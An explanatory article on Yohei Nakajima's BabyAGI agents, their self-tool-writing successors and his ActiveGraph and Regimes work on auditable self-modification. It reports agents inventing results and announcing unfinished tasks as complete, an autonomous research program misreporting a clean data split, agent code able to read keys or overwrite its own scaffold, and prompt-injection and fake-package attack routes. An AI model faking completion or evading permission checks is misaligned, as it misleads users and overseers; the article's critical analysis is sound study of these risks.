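# Yohei Nakajima, BabyAGI and the case for self-building AI agents

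## Who is Yohei Nakajima, and how did BabyAGI work?

Yohei Nakajima is a venture capitalist in Seattle who published BabyAGI in spring 2023. BabyAGI is a program of about a hundred lines that lets an AI language model work through a to-do list it writes itself. The model carries out a task, adds new tasks based on the result, reorders the list and starts the next one, without anyone prompting it between tasks. BabyAGI and a rival program, Auto-GPT, set off that spring's boom in AI agents. Nakajima has kept building agents, including some that write their own tools. His 2026 system, ActiveGraph, records every change an agent makes to itself.

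According to AI Engineer's *Yohei Nakajima*, a speaker biography from 2026, he studied economics, finance and leadership at Claremont McKenna College and began organising startup communities in Los Angeles in 2009. He then joined Techstars, which runs accelerator programmes for young companies, where he helped launch the Disney Accelerator and became director of pipeline, finding startups for the whole network. At the investment firm Scrum Ventures, he worked with Nintendo, Panasonic and Dentsu on corporate innovation. In 2020 he and Jessica Jackley founded Untapped Capital to back founders outside the established venture networks. Its investments are small, usually $100,000 to $250,000, according to The Desi VC's *E114*, a podcast episode from May 2023.

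Nakajima warns users of his code that he "has never held a job as a developer", in a README reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. But he had tinkered since high school, and at Techstars and Scrum he wrote spreadsheet scripts to avoid data entry. In a late 2023 podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*, he said that when he started his own fund, he began coding a contact database, decided that a general partner shouldn't spend his time that way, and rebuilt it with no-code tools, tweeting as he went. Founders of no-code companies started writing to him, and other investors sent him their no-code deals. He did the same with NFTs and then with AI, and publishing prototypes became a way to find investments. He told the host of Every's *Building AI That Builds Itself* in 2024 that he shares what he learns through code,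 as some investors do through blog posts. From August 2022 he built one or two small projects a week on OpenAI's models, and BabyAGI was roughly the seventieth.

### From AI founder to task list

In March 2023, people on Twitter were playing a game called HustleGPT. A player took a small sum, often $100, made ChatGPT a "co-founder" and tried to grow a business on its advice. Nakajima wanted to join in but had no time. He noticed that the players mostly did whatever ChatGPT told them, and he wondered whether he could take the person out altogether. He gave himself a weekend to prototype an autonomous startup founder.

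Nakajima modeled the prototype on his own working day. He works down his task list from the top, adds tasks as results and emails come in, and occasionally reorders the list. The prototype did the same. Given the objective of starting a mobile health company, it produced text about the business model, fundraising, hiring and competitors, and kept going. He posted a video, which by his account quickly reached a million impressions. Viewers asked whether it could do anything other than start companies, so he tried "make the world a better place", and then paper clips, a reference to an old thought experiment about dangerous AI. This brought him messages from people worried about the technology and from people impatient for it.

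The name came from a friend who replied to Nakajima's post by asking whether he had just built a "baby AGI", as he recalled in Arize AI's *What Is BabyAGI?*, a conference interview from the same spring. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a still hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's. Nakajima wrote the idea up as a paper titled "Task-Driven Autonomous Agent", but when people asked for the code, he found that title a mouthful and used the nickname. According to the README, he does not mean to imply that the program is AGI.

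Accounts of the release date differ by a few days because there were two releases. Nakajima first shared the Task-Driven Autonomous Agent on Twitter on 28 March 2023, according to his original README, which an early copy of the repository preserves (GitHub's *babyagi*). The code followed in a repository created, according to its metadata, at 00:40 UTC on 3 April, which was still Sunday 2 April in Seattle. The March agent could search the web and add to files because Nakajima had connected it to LangChain, a library for linking prompts together, and to the automation service Zapier. He removed all of this before releasing the code because he wanted to show people a framework they could build on. The released version had 140 lines, of which 105 were code, including the prompts.

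### The parts

A language model such as GPT-4 is an AI system that has learned to continue text. It answers one prompt, then does nothing until a person or another program calls it again. An agent is a language model inside a program that calls it repeatedly, so that it can take several steps toward a goal without a person prompting each one. The ordinary code around the model, which supplies its prompts, memory, tools and loop, is called the scaffold. BabyAGI consists entirely of scaffold, because Nakajima trained no model of his own and paid OpenAI for each call to one of its models.

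The remaining part is the memory, which the scaffold has to keep because the model has no record of earlier calls. Nakajima used Pinecone, a commercial vector database, which finds texts by similarity of meaning. Belcic and Stryker explain in *What is BabyAGI?* that the database holds each task result as an embedding. An embedding is a long list of numbers, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To search, the program turns the query into an embedding too and retrieves the stored entries closest to it.

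### The loop

The wording of BabyAGI's three prompts survives in a user's copy, Scrapbox's *BabyAGI*, and almost word for word in LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, where LangChain's developers rebuilt the program on their own library and printed both the full code and a sample run. Each prompt is a template whose blanks the scaffold fills in:

| Prompt | What goes in | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
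| Execution | The objective, the names of some finished tasks, and the task now at the top of the list | Free text, which the scaffold treats as the result |
| Task creation | The objective, the latest result, the task behind it, and the tasks still open | New tasks |
| Prioritisation | The objective, the names of all open tasks, and the number to start from | The same tasks, renumbered in a new order |

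In each cycle, the scaffold takes the first task off the list and sends it to the model in the execution prompt. It stores the reply in the vector database with the task's name attached. It then sends the reply back to the model in the task-creation prompt, splits the answer into lines and adds each line to the list as a task. Finally, it sends the model the prioritisation prompt and replaces the whole list with the answer. Nakajima called this repeating cycle of three model calls "three prompts looped around a while true loop".

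The memory had a limited role. In LangChain's version, the scaffold searches the database before each execution call for the five stored results closest to the objective, but it gives the model only the names of the tasks that produced them. A model about to write a report would receive the task name "gather the data" but not the data itself. A finding could reach later work only through the wording of new tasks created in response to it.

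Repetition had a similar cause. Nakajima told Arize AI that BabyAGI retrieved relevant past tasks when creating new ones, to reduce repeats. In both copies of the prompts, however, the finished tasks go into the execution prompt. The task-creation prompt lists only the unfinished ones, with an instruction not to overlap with them, so nothing in it keeps the model from proposing a task it completed ten cycles earlier. Nakajima had originally added the prioritisation step to remove duplicates, after seeing the prototype create the same tasks twice, and then thought it might as well reorder the list too. But the published prioritisation prompt includes the instruction "Do not remove any tasks", which rules out removing duplicates. Nakajima said that spring that repetition was "absolutely not solved".

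The design includes no check for whether the program has finished. The README on GitHub describes an infinite loop, with a warning that running it continuously can use a lot of paid API calls. LangChain added an optional cap on the number of cycles, and in its JavaScript edition, *BabyAGI*, the loop also ends if the task list is empty. An empty list is unlikely, since one step keeps adding tasks and the next is instructed not to remove any.

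### One objective, two cycles

LangChain's sample run shows all of this on a small scale. Its objective is to write a weather report for San Francisco today, its first task is "Make a todo list", and it is limited to three cycles.

In the first cycle, the execution prompt contains the objective, an empty memory and the task. The model returns four steps: check the day's temperature range, gather temperature data, analyse the data and create a report, and publish it. The scaffold stores these steps as the task's result, not as new tasks, so the task list is now empty. The task-creation prompt then gives this result to the model, and after prioritisation the list holds five tasks, numbered 2 to 6: gather the expected temperature range, collect data on rain, analyse the data and create the report, check current conditions, and publish. The order is already slightly wrong, because the check of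 current conditions comes after the report that would need it.

The second cycle runs task 2. The prompt now includes the name of one finished task, "Make a todo list", from memory. The model replies that it has gathered the data and that temperatures will range from 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. It has gathered no data, because the program has no connection to a weather service or the web, and the figures are a plausible continuation of the prompt. The scaffold cannot detect this, so it stores the reply as a result and prompts the model for more tasks. The model returns five, including the average temperature, the probability of rain (collecting data on rain was already on the list), weather warnings and historical patterns. Prioritisation then moves current conditions to the top and leaves nine tasks open.

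Each cycle removes one task and adds however many the model proposes, so the list grows whenever the model proposes more than one. In this run it proposed five each time, and the list went from one task to five to nine. The task of writing the report was third in line after the first cycle and eighth after the second. In the third cycle the model gave the day's temperature range as 60 to 70 degrees, contradicting its earlier answer, which the memory had not supplied. The run then reached its cap, after nine calls to the model, without producing a weather report.

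### What it could not do

LangChain's developers described BabyAGI as an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks", and the weather run supports that description. Their remedy was to add tools. In LangChain's *BabyAGI with Tools*, the execution step can call a web search, so a task like "check current conditions" may actually get done. Search doesn't fix the growing task list or the memory that returns titles without contents, because those faults are in the loop itself.

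Nakajima did not dispute any of this. He told Arize AI that people were already disappointed that BabyAGI could not do everything for them, but that it was only ever meant as something to build on. He had deliberately left the prompts almost unrevised because he wanted the code to be as free of opinions as possible. This is a fair defence of a 105-line demonstration. But the original program is poor evidence of what agents could or could not do in 2023, because Nakajima had removed the parts that interacted with the outside world.

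Auto-GPT was the more complete product. Toran Bruce Richards, who runs the Edinburgh company Significant Gravitas, uploaded it on 30 March, according to Kahn's Fortune article *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023). In Nakajima's slightly different recollection, Auto-GPT was already out with around 40 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, and gained many more after his paper appeared. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* contrasts Auto-GPT, which plans one step at a time, with BabyAGI, which plans a whole sequence and then acts on it. That is about half right, because BabyAGI rewrites its sequence after every task. The practical difference was size. Kahn attributed BabyAGI's popularity partly to its simpler code and partly to its whimsical name, while Nakajima thought that people who found BabyAGI too limited went to Auto-GPT because they wanted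 a full solution.

### The boom of spring 2023

Within days, code contributions were piling up. By 5 April Nakajima was apologising in the README for not having reviewed them all, explaining that he ran a venture firm by day and would get to them at night once his children were in bed. He told Cognitive Revolution that by the end of the week after the release, several dozen projects were building on the framework, many of them the work of two or three people who were much better developers than he was. Fortune ran Kahn's article on 15 April. Auto-GPT passed 100,000 stars that spring, overtaking PyTorch, the standard library for training neural networks. BabyAGI had far fewer, but in May 2025 Ecosyste.ms still recorded 21,445 stars and 2,808 forks, which are copies other developers make to change the code.

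Counting the people who starred the code is easier than establishing what people got done with these programs. Kahn lists the uses then circulating: an automated sales-prospecting operation on BabyAGI, product research and podcast preparation on Auto-GPT, and several attempts at having an agent write, test and debug software. His evidence for BabyAGI was largely videos that users had tweeted, and people rarely tweet failed runs. None of these accounts gives a success rate. Gizmodo judged that the general-purpose agents of the time had only limited capacity for specific tasks beyond making lists.

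The best-described use is Nakajima's own, from later in 2023, and it relied on versions with web search. Before a call with a large public company, he would have the agent research its business units, revenue and costs, and propose three uses of language models for each unit. For a company with seven units, he had 21 ideas to skim as the call began. He estimated that ten seconds of typing and thirty of reading replaced fifteen minutes of research he would otherwise have skipped. If the agent missed a unit or proposed a bad idea, he left it out. He generally advised beginners to use agents for work they wished they had time for, where a poor result would do little harm, and to keep them away from anything critical.

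Nakajima briefly looked into turning BabyAGI into a company and talked to a few investors and startup studios. But he did not want to be a chief executive while running a fund, having tried something similar with an NFT collection. He preferred to invest in the teams that were taking the idea in different directions.

Agents have improved a lot since the weather report. The research group METR measures them by their 50% time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, timed on human experts, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR's collection includes 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. According to the early 2026 essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The estimate of its horizon was imprecise,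 anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had too few tasks hard enough to measure it. Developers have since released stronger models.

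## Why did he turn to agents that write their own tools?

Nakajima had released BabyAGI without tools so that other people could add them, and then spent much of 2023 adding them himself. He published modified versions named in alphabetical order: BabyBeeAGI, BabyCatAGI, BabyDeerAGI, BabyElfAGI and BabyFoxAGI. The publication Every counted seven iterations. By autumn 2024 he had concluded that adding tools by hand was the wrong way to build a general agent, and that a developer should write a small core and let the model write the rest.

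### Five versions by hand

In BabyBeeAGI, Nakajima gave the model tools, which AI Agent Store's *Agentic AI Comparison* lists as text completion, web scraping and an optional web search. He also combined several of the loop's jobs into one long task-management prompt and ran it on GPT-4. That made the program slower and caused occasional errors, according to E2B's *Task management & functionality BabyAGI expansion*, an entry in a directory of agents.

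BabyCatAGI addressed the original's ever-growing task list and its memory of titles without contents. The model plans once, at the start, and the scaffold works through a fixed list. When a task depends on earlier ones, the scaffold puts their results into the prompt, so the model has the data when it writes a report. Web search became a small agent of its own, which E2B describes as searching, downloading pages, cutting them into pieces and extracting what is relevant. The whole program was about 300 lines. Because the model plans only once, it can't adjust the plan to what it finds along the way.

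BabyDeerAGI ran tasks in parallel. Knowing the dependencies between tasks helps with this, because it shows which ones can run at the same time. BabyDeerAGI also needed only GPT-3.5-turbo, a cheaper model than GPT-4, and could ask the user for input, according to AI Agent Store's *BabyDeerAGI*.

With BabyElfAGI, Nakajima introduced a standard format for skills, so that a developer could add a new one without rewriting the program. He also let the model read, write and review the program's own code, as E2B notes in its list. In the later BabyFoxAGI, the model writes a reflection at the end of each run, and the scaffold retrieves the most relevant reflection before a later run to guide the new task list. E2B's *Mod of BabyAGI with a new parallel UI panel* describes the task lists as slowly improving, but gives no measurements.

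As Nakajima added features, the code grew from about a hundred lines in the original BabyAGI to about 350 in BabyDeerAGI and 895 in BabyElfAGI. The additions gave users a better search tool, parallel tasks and a handful of skills, but Nakajima had to think of each one in advance.

### The argument for a smaller core

Nakajima concluded from his efforts to expand BabyAGI that the best way to build a general agent is to build "the simplest thing that can build itself". He wrote this in the README for BabyAGI 2, the autumn 2024 rebuild of the project, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces.

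The argument is that a developer who adds abilities by hand never finishes, because each ability serves only some of the tasks a user might set. Most tools are short programs, which language models can now write. So the developer should supply only what the model needs to write, store and run tools, and the users' tasks will determine which tools it writes.

The claim about hand-building fits Nakajima's own circumstances. He told Every that he codes "in bursts" between chores, for instance when he reaches his children's school five minutes early, and that he is always asking how to cut work he dislikes from his day. Someone with that schedule can't write a tool for everything. The claim is weaker for agents in general, because hand-built tools scale well when enough people build them. For example, the company Composio supplies ready-made connections to other software, and Nakajima's next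 agent, Pippin, can use it to reach more than 250 tools, according to SourcePulse's directory entry *pippin*.

He had a demonstration of the claim about code in Ditto, a coding agent he had released by October 2024. On Every's podcast, he and the host used it to build a game of Snake and an app for keeping track of people the host intended to meet. Snake is a standard programming exercise, and a model will have seen many versions of it in training, so the second app was the better test. But both were small programs built with a person watching, and a self-building agent has to write code that works when nobody is checking it.

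### Functions in a database

BabyAGI 2 is built around a framework called functionz, which keeps an agent's functions in a database. Each function is a named piece of code that does one job, and the database stores it with a description, the outside libraries it imports, the other functions it depends on and the secret keys it needs. In the README's example, a function that calculates the volume of a cylinder depends on another that calculates the area of a circle. When a program calls the first, the framework loads the second automatically.

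Triggers and a log also help manage the collection of functions. A trigger runs a function in response to an event. For example, adding a function can prompt the model to write a description of it. Nakajima warns that careless triggers can set each other off in an endless chain. The log records every call, including its inputs, outputs, running time and errors, and which functions triggered which others, but it doesn't restrict what can run. He later based ActiveGraph on a log of this kind.

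The self-building part is a function called `process_user_input`, which first checks whether an existing function can handle a request. If none can, the model breaks the job into small reusable components, writes the missing ones and combines them into a final function. The README's sample request is to get the day's score from ESPN and email it to someone. That might produce separate functions to fetch a page, find the score and send email, and a later request for an emailed weather forecast could reuse the email function.

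To help choose a function, the framework can turn each function's description into an embedding and look for functions whose descriptions are similar to a request. If the model's description overstates what a function does, a later search may return that function for a job it can't do.

With a second function, `self_build`, a user describes a type of person, such as a salesperson at a software company, and chooses how many tasks to generate. The model generates tasks that person might want done and passes each to `process_user_input`, which writes any missing functions. Nakajima labelled both functions experimental and described the code they generate as minimal.

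In a talk in November 2024, which Foundation Capital's *The paradox of self-building agents* summarises, he sorted agents into four levels:

| Level | When the agent gets a new tool |
|---|---|
| 0 | Never; it has only the tools its developer supplied |
| 1 | When a user asks for one |
| 2 | When a task needs one, without anyone asking |
| 3 | Before any task needs it, in anticipation |

On this scale, `process_user_input` belongs at level 2, and `self_build` is a modest attempt at level 3. Foundation Capital placed most of the AI tools then in use at level 0.

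### One request through BabyAGI 2o

A few weeks after BabyAGI 2, Nakajima (2024) released *babyagi 2o*, a much smaller program whose name is a joke on OpenAI's naming habits. The whole agent is 174 lines of Python and has no database. The model starts with three tools: one creates or updates a tool, another installs a Python package, and the last marks the task as completed.

In each round, the scaffold sends the model the conversation so far. If the model replies with a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool and adds up to 5,000 characters of its output to the conversation. If the tool crashes, the scaffold adds the error message so the model can rewrite the tool in the next round. The run ends when the model calls the completion tool or after 50 rounds.

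In October 2024, the Japanese consultancy WEEL asked 2o, running on GPT-4, for a function to display the current time. It published the full log in *【babyagi-2o】自分でエラー修正できるAIエージェント!GPT-4oと比較してみた*, whose title describes 2o as an agent that can fix its own errors.

In the first round, GPT-4 called the tool-creating tool with a suitable function, but it put raw line breaks into a data format that doesn't allow them, so the software between the program and OpenAI rejected the reply. In the second round, GPT-4 sent a well-formed version, and the scaffold ran the code and registered the new tool. In the third, the model called the tool and got the time, in the fourth it put the time into a sentence, and in the fifth it marked the task as completed. The agent used five language-model calls to report the time. It was one in the afternoon in Japan, but the answer gave the time as four in the morning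 without mentioning that the clock was set to UTC.

The code shows that GPT-4 never saw the error it appears to have fixed. 2o passes on errors that occur inside tools, but when the model's reply itself causes an error, the scaffold prints it on the user's screen and leaves it out of the conversation. So in the second round GPT-4 received exactly the same prompt as in the first, and this time formatted its answer correctly. The rejection may even have helped. The first version of the function printed the time without returning it, and the scaffold passes on only what a function returns, so the model would have received an empty result.

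WEEL also tried two of the examples in Nakajima's README, which he had said "sometimes" work. When asked to summarise the headlines on the news site Techmeme, 2o produced a plausible list, but the testers searched Techmeme's front page for the items and found none. This is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because a summary rarely repeats a headline word for word. ChatGPT, given the same request, also reported a delay in Google's app store case and a dispute over a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, so 2o had probably fetched some real news. Still, the testers were right to complain that they couldn't tell where the news came from.

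The other example was a Halloween flyer with a computer-generated background. Over several attempts, some runs ended with an error. In the others, the program reported that it had completed the task, but the image file was missing or corrupt. WEEL judged the program not yet practical.

The false announcements have the same cause as the invented temperatures in BabyAGI's weather report. The completion tool contains one line, which returns "Task marked as completed", and nothing in the scaffold checks whether the flyer exists. Letting the model write its own tools had connected BabyAGI to the outside world, but the model's output was still the only evidence that a task was done.

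On this evidence, the claim that models could write working code was only partly true in 2024. The clock test used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, according to its log, and that model was already old. 2o used the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet by default. Results on METR's software tasks show that the claim has become much stronger since then.

### Does an agent gain from keeping its tools?

Even with better coding models, the argument holds only if the functions an agent writes now make its later tasks easier. There are reasons to expect that they will. An agent can reuse a stored function instead of writing it again, and a function that has worked before will probably work again, whereas a model asked to rewrite it may introduce a new mistake. Complex functions can also build on simple ones, as in the cylinder example.

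But the dependencies that let functions build on each other also spread mistakes. If the function for the area of a circle is wrong, so is every volume computed from it, and an agent that prefers existing functions will keep using the faulty one. Progress in models also weakens the case for a library. A model that can write any short function correctly in a few seconds has less need for stored ones, and searching a large collection for the right one takes effort. The case for keeping functions therefore depends more and more on reliability, since a person can inspect and test a stored function once and then rely on it. BabyAGI 2 allows such checks but doesn't require them.

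Neither program tested the assumption. BabyAGI 2 stores its functions, but its self-building agents were drafts, and when Ecosyste.ms checked the repository in May 2025, the latest change dated from 6 November 2024. The published version of BabyAGI 2o accepts one task and then exits, losing its functions, although Nakajima lists their reuse in future tasks among its features. He hoped to join the two programs so that the tools would persist. A useful experiment would give the same series of tasks to an agent with a growing library and to one that starts afresh each time. He reports no such comparison in his READMEs.

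### Running code that nobody has read

Nakajima warns users about both programs. In the BabyAGI 2 README, he describes it as a way to share ideas and spark discussion, not "meant for production use". The package's page on PyPI, the public index from which most Python users would install it, omits that warning but includes his caution that the self-building features may not work as intended. He advises 2o users to run the program in a safe environment and to be careful what they ask for.

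The 2o scaffold runs whatever code the model submits as soon as it arrives, without showing it to the user first, and with the same permissions as the program itself. On a personal computer, that usually means the code can read, change or delete the user's files and send data over the internet. It could also do damage by mistake, for example if a function meant to tidy up temporary files deletes the wrong folder.

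Passwords and keys are exposed too. At the start of a run, the scaffold searches the computer's settings for names that look like access keys and lists them in the prompt to show the model which services it can use. The prompt includes only the names, but any function the model writes can look up the values. The generated code also shares a workspace with the agent's own code, so a new function replaces any scaffold function with the same name. The model could overwrite the code that runs tools, deliberately or by accident.

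Outsiders can attack 2o in two ways. The agent installs any package the model names, and language models sometimes invent package names, which an attacker can register and fill with harmful code. PyPI's operators say they distribute packages but do not audit them. The agent also reads web pages, which can contain text written to steer a language model. Such text might make an ordinary chatbot give a bad answer, but 2o's model can also write code and have it run at once.

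Nakajima tests the program on Replit, an online service for writing and running code, which keeps faulty code away from his own files. But this doesn't protect the keys he gives the program, and anyone who got one could run up charges on his account.

### Pippin

Nakajima's next self-building agent, Pippin, began with a drawing of a unicorn. OpenAI's model o1-mini had drawn it in SVG, a format that describes an image in code, and Nakajima posted it on X. When someone asked for the unicorn's name, he showed the picture to ChatGPT, which suggested Pippin, and he posted a screenshot of the answer. In the README for *Pippin*, he writes that this prompted the creation, without his knowledge, of a memecoin, a crypto token whose price depends mostly on attention. According to IQ.wiki, a crypto encyclopedia, an unaffiliated third party launched the coin on the Solana blockchain.

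He decided to turn Pippin into a family-friendly AI influencer, developing the character in public and releasing the code. The character is supposed to live its life around the clock. This suits an agent descended from BabyAGI, because a program's inability to detect when it has finished matters less if it is meant to run indefinitely.

The owner of such a "digital being" gives it objectives and a personality. The program then carries out what Nakajima calls Activities, which a separate component selects, and records its actions and their outcomes. It can also create and test new Activities in pursuit of its objectives, according to GitHub's *Pippin, The Digital Being Framework for Autonomous Agents*. 2o lacks this testing step, although a test may show only that an Activity runs, not that it was worth adding.

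The crypto news site ChainCatcher describes two kinds of memory in the unicorn character. Short-term memory holds its current thoughts, and long-term memory stores earlier ones as vectors, to be retrieved in similar situations. The mechanism described is the vector search that BabyAGI already used, though ChainCatcher says the result has a coherence "that only living beings possess". The site also reports that Nakajima calls the character's stutters and rambling "sway" and considers them part of its charm. They would be harder to accept in an agent that handles email.

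The token complicated the experiment because each new ability Nakajima gave Pippin was now also news for people who held the coin and stood to gain from attention to it, whatever his own reasons for building. A stranger launched the token, but that does not show whether Nakajima later received or held any of it.

On 25 February 2026, the crypto exchange MEXC put the token's market value at $810 million, the 73rd highest of any cryptocurrency (*PIPPIN Token Surges 9.9% as AI-Generated Meme Coin Reaches Top 100*, 2026). The software had attracted far less interest, with 541 GitHub stars by SourcePulse's count, a small fraction of BabyAGI's total. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in circulation, so the $810 million is not a sum that anyone had paid or could collect. If a few holders own most of a memecoin, they can't all sell at the latest price.

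## Can an agent that changes itself be checked and undone?

When BabyAGI 2o rewrites one of its tools, the new version replaces the old one. If the new version is worse, the user can't easily find out what changed or restore the old version. Nakajima worked on this problem in three 2026 papers. He proposed a way to build agents so that their owners can see and undo every change, tested a self-improving agent built that way, and then corrected part of what he had claimed.

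Nakajima (2026) argues in *The Log is the Agent* that self-modification is dangerous on a conventional system because it is "invisible and irreversible". Self-modification here means an agent changing its own prompts, rules, tools or code, but not the model's weights. Suppose an agent edits its prompt on Monday and its answers are worse by Friday. The prompt, rules, tool calls and results are usually stored in different places, so the owner may be unable to tell which edit caused the decline, or what the agent had done before that edit.

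### One log for work and for changes

Nakajima's alternative is an open-source system called ActiveGraph. Its core is an event log, which the program adds entries to without altering existing ones. Each entry, or event, records what happened, which part of the program did it, when, and usually which earlier event caused it. Tool calls and edits to rules are both events.

The program computes the agent's current state by reading the log from the beginning. This state is a graph of objects, such as companies, questions and claims, and the relations between them, such as a link from a claim to its evidence. If the agent has edited a prompt five times, the log contains all five edits and the graph contains the latest version. No part of the program may change the graph directly, because rereading the log would then produce a different graph.

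A behaviour in ActiveGraph is a piece of code that runs when the graph changes in a certain way, such as when a new question arrives. It can be an ordinary function or call a language model. Its results go into the log as new events, which change the graph and may set off other behaviours, so ActiveGraph needs no central loop like BabyAGI's. Nakajima traces this design to the "blackboard" systems of the 1970s and 1980s, in which specialised programs coordinated through a shared store of data. He thinks these systems failed to spread because people had to write every specialised program by hand, which language models make unnecessary.

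In the paper's demonstration, ActiveGraph researches three companies for an investor. The user's goal is the second event in the log. A planning behaviour responds by adding a company, Northwind Robotics, to the graph. This addition triggers another behaviour, which asks a language model for research questions. Other behaviours then search a set of documents for answers, extract claims, look for contradictions and write a memo.

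The run produced 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. The final graph had 93 objects, including 24 questions, 25 claims and three memos. A reader can trace the claim that Northwind's revenue grew by 28% back to its source document and the model call that produced it. The demonstration comes with recorded answers, so anyone can repeat the run in under thirty seconds without paying for a model. It therefore tests the system's record-keeping. A traceable claim can still be false, and Nakajima states that he measured no gain in task performance.

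### Going back and trying again

A replay rebuilds an agent's past state from its log. Because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, the program reuses the recorded answers, looking each one up by a short fingerprint computed from the request. In strict replay, the program also reruns the behaviours, compares every event with the original and stops at the first difference. This catches code that depends on something outside the log, such as the time of day.

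A fork is a second run that shares the first run's log up to a chosen point and then continues separately. If a run has 200 steps and the owner wants to change a setting at step 150, the fork reuses the recorded answers for the first 149 steps and makes new model calls only after that. An agent could test a change to itself by applying it in a fork and comparing the outcome with that of the original run. As of May 2026, Nakajima had not yet built such an agent.

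The owner can undo a bad prompt edit by restoring the old prompt, but any mistaken claims the agent wrote under the bad prompt stay in the graph. A fork from before the edit leaves out those claims, but also any good work the agent has done since. The log helps mainly by showing which claims came after the edit.

Recording a harmful change does not prevent it, so ActiveGraph also has permission policies. Nakajima (2026) gave examples in *Active Graph Agent Runtime (BabyAGI 4)*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair. An agent might add a source article freely, need a person's approval to edit a prompt, and have to check for contradictions before changing a fact. To change a protected part of the graph, the agent proposes a patch, which takes effect only after it passes the required tests or a person approves it.

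Nakajima uses this arrangement in ActiveGraph Lab, a research agent that reads the project's posts and code, proposes experiments and asks him before running them. He says it found an error in its own code, asked permission to fix it and wrote a change that he merged. This is encouraging, but he doesn't describe any attempt to get a harmful change past the policies.

He also acknowledged in the talk that developers can get similar records with conventional tools if they deliberately add them. Some self-improving agents keep their old versions. AlphaSignal AI's *When AI agents learn to engineer themselves* explains that the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own Python code, has an archive of successful versions that it can return to and develop in new directions. Self-modification on other systems can therefore sometimes be checked and undone. ActiveGraph's advantage is that it gives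 developers both records by default, in the same place as the agent's work.

### A loop that repairs its own agent

In June, Nakajima (2026) tested the idea in *Regimes*. Regimes is a program that repairs an agent running on ActiveGraph. It followed earlier experiments in self-modification, which he described in two posts, "Self-modification is not binary" and "Code without authority".

The agent's task was LongMemEval-S, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories. Many answers depend on details from several conversations. The agent searched the history for relevant passages and put them in a prompt, and the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered. For most of the questions the model got wrong, the right passages were already in the prompt.

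Each round of Regimes starts with a diagnosis. The agent answers 50 questions, and an ordinary program classifies its wrong answers by cause. For example, a relevant passage may have been cut for lack of space, or the model may have received the passage but misused it. The most common cause that Regimes can address determines which part of the agent it may edit. If that cause is misused passages, it may edit the prompt.

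A language model then receives the failed questions and writes a repair. Regimes checks the repair's form, runs it in an isolated environment and has the repaired agent answer the same 50 questions. If the targeted kind of failure is less common and overall accuracy has not dropped, the repair goes on to a held-out test of 100 questions that were not used to write it. If accuracy on those questions does not fall, Regimes promotes the repair, which means adding it to the agent. Otherwise it discards the repair. The log also keeps failed proposals, so a later attempt can avoid repeating them.

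An early run showed why the held-out test matters. The repair raised the agent's accuracy by 0.18, from 0.70 to 0.88, on the questions used to write it, but by only 0.04 on the held-out ones. It included advice tailored to particular questions, such as how to count weddings.

Keeping the two sets apart can be difficult. *The Safeguards Have to Run* (2026) describes an autonomous research program that was learning to tell whether two recordings were of the same song. The program reported a clean split between training and test data, but it had divided pairs of recordings at random, so the same recording could appear in both sets, paired with a different recording each time. In Regimes, no question appears in both sets within a run.

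Nakajima then ran Regimes on five new splits, drawing the questions for each from the same pool of 500:

| Split | Held-out accuracy before | Held-out accuracy after | Answers corrected | Answers broken | Repairs promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 23 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 101 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

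Accuracy rose by 0.05 to 0.10 in four splits and by 0.01 in the fifth. The gains in splits 5 and 7 are statistically significant on their own, but only the gain in split 5 remains significant after correcting for five tests. Even that result is somewhat overstated, because Regimes used the same 100 questions to judge four repairs in a row. The splits also overlap, so they aren't five independent experiments. The best evidence for a real effect is that very few correct answers became wrong in the four splits with larger gains.

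One of the broken answers shows how a repair can go wrong. In split 7, Regimes promoted seven instructions. Most were general, such as trusting the retrieved passages and combining information from several conversations, but one told the model always to use the most recent value in questions about updated facts. Before the repair, the agent had correctly answered a held-out question about how many times the user had worn a new pair of Converse shoes. The benchmark labels this as a question about an updated fact, so the rule applied, but finding the right answer, six, required counting. Nakajima wants to replace such instructions with code that first checks whether a rule fits the question, but he has not built it.

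### How much did the tests catch?

Regimes promotes any repair that doesn't lower the held-out score, and this standard was too low. Nakajima estimates that the agent's score varies by 0.02 to 0.04 by chance alone, so a repair with no effect has at least an even chance of passing. In split 101, Regimes kept adding repairs after it had run out of useful ones. Nakajima proposes requiring a gain of about 0.02 and stopping when the gains level off.

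The figures for split 101 are also hard to interpret. Its five prompt repairs produced gains of 0.01, 0.07, 0.09, zero and 0.01. According to Nakajima, each figure compares the agent with and without the newest repair. But in both split 5 and split 101, the last figure exactly matches the total gain over the original agent, as do the numbers of answers corrected and broken. If the figures are totals, the agent lost nine correct answers out of 100 between its third and fourth prompt repairs, a loss that the held-out test should have prevented.

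Across the five splits, the held-out test rejected two of the 16 repairs that reached it. Nakajima writes in the paper's abstract that the test rejected many repairs that worked only on the original questions, but most rejections came earlier. Of the 44 repairs the model wrote, one failed the check of its form and 27 failed on the original 50 questions.

Nakajima also did not run an ablation to show whether the diagnosis helps, which he calls the main open question. This experiment would give the model the same failed questions without the diagnosis and put its repairs through the same tests. The diagnosis would also be unavailable in ordinary use, because the classifier relies on the benchmark's key to where the evidence is. Because he did not compare ActiveGraph with a conventional system, the gains are not evidence that an event log makes agents better at improving themselves.

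The log is incomplete for the early run in which the gain shrank from 0.18 to 0.04. Nakajima saved only the overall change in the held-out score, so nobody can check which answers changed. For the five later splits, he published the individual results but not the recorded model answers. Other researchers can therefore recompute his statistics, but they can't replay the runs unless he gives them the recordings.

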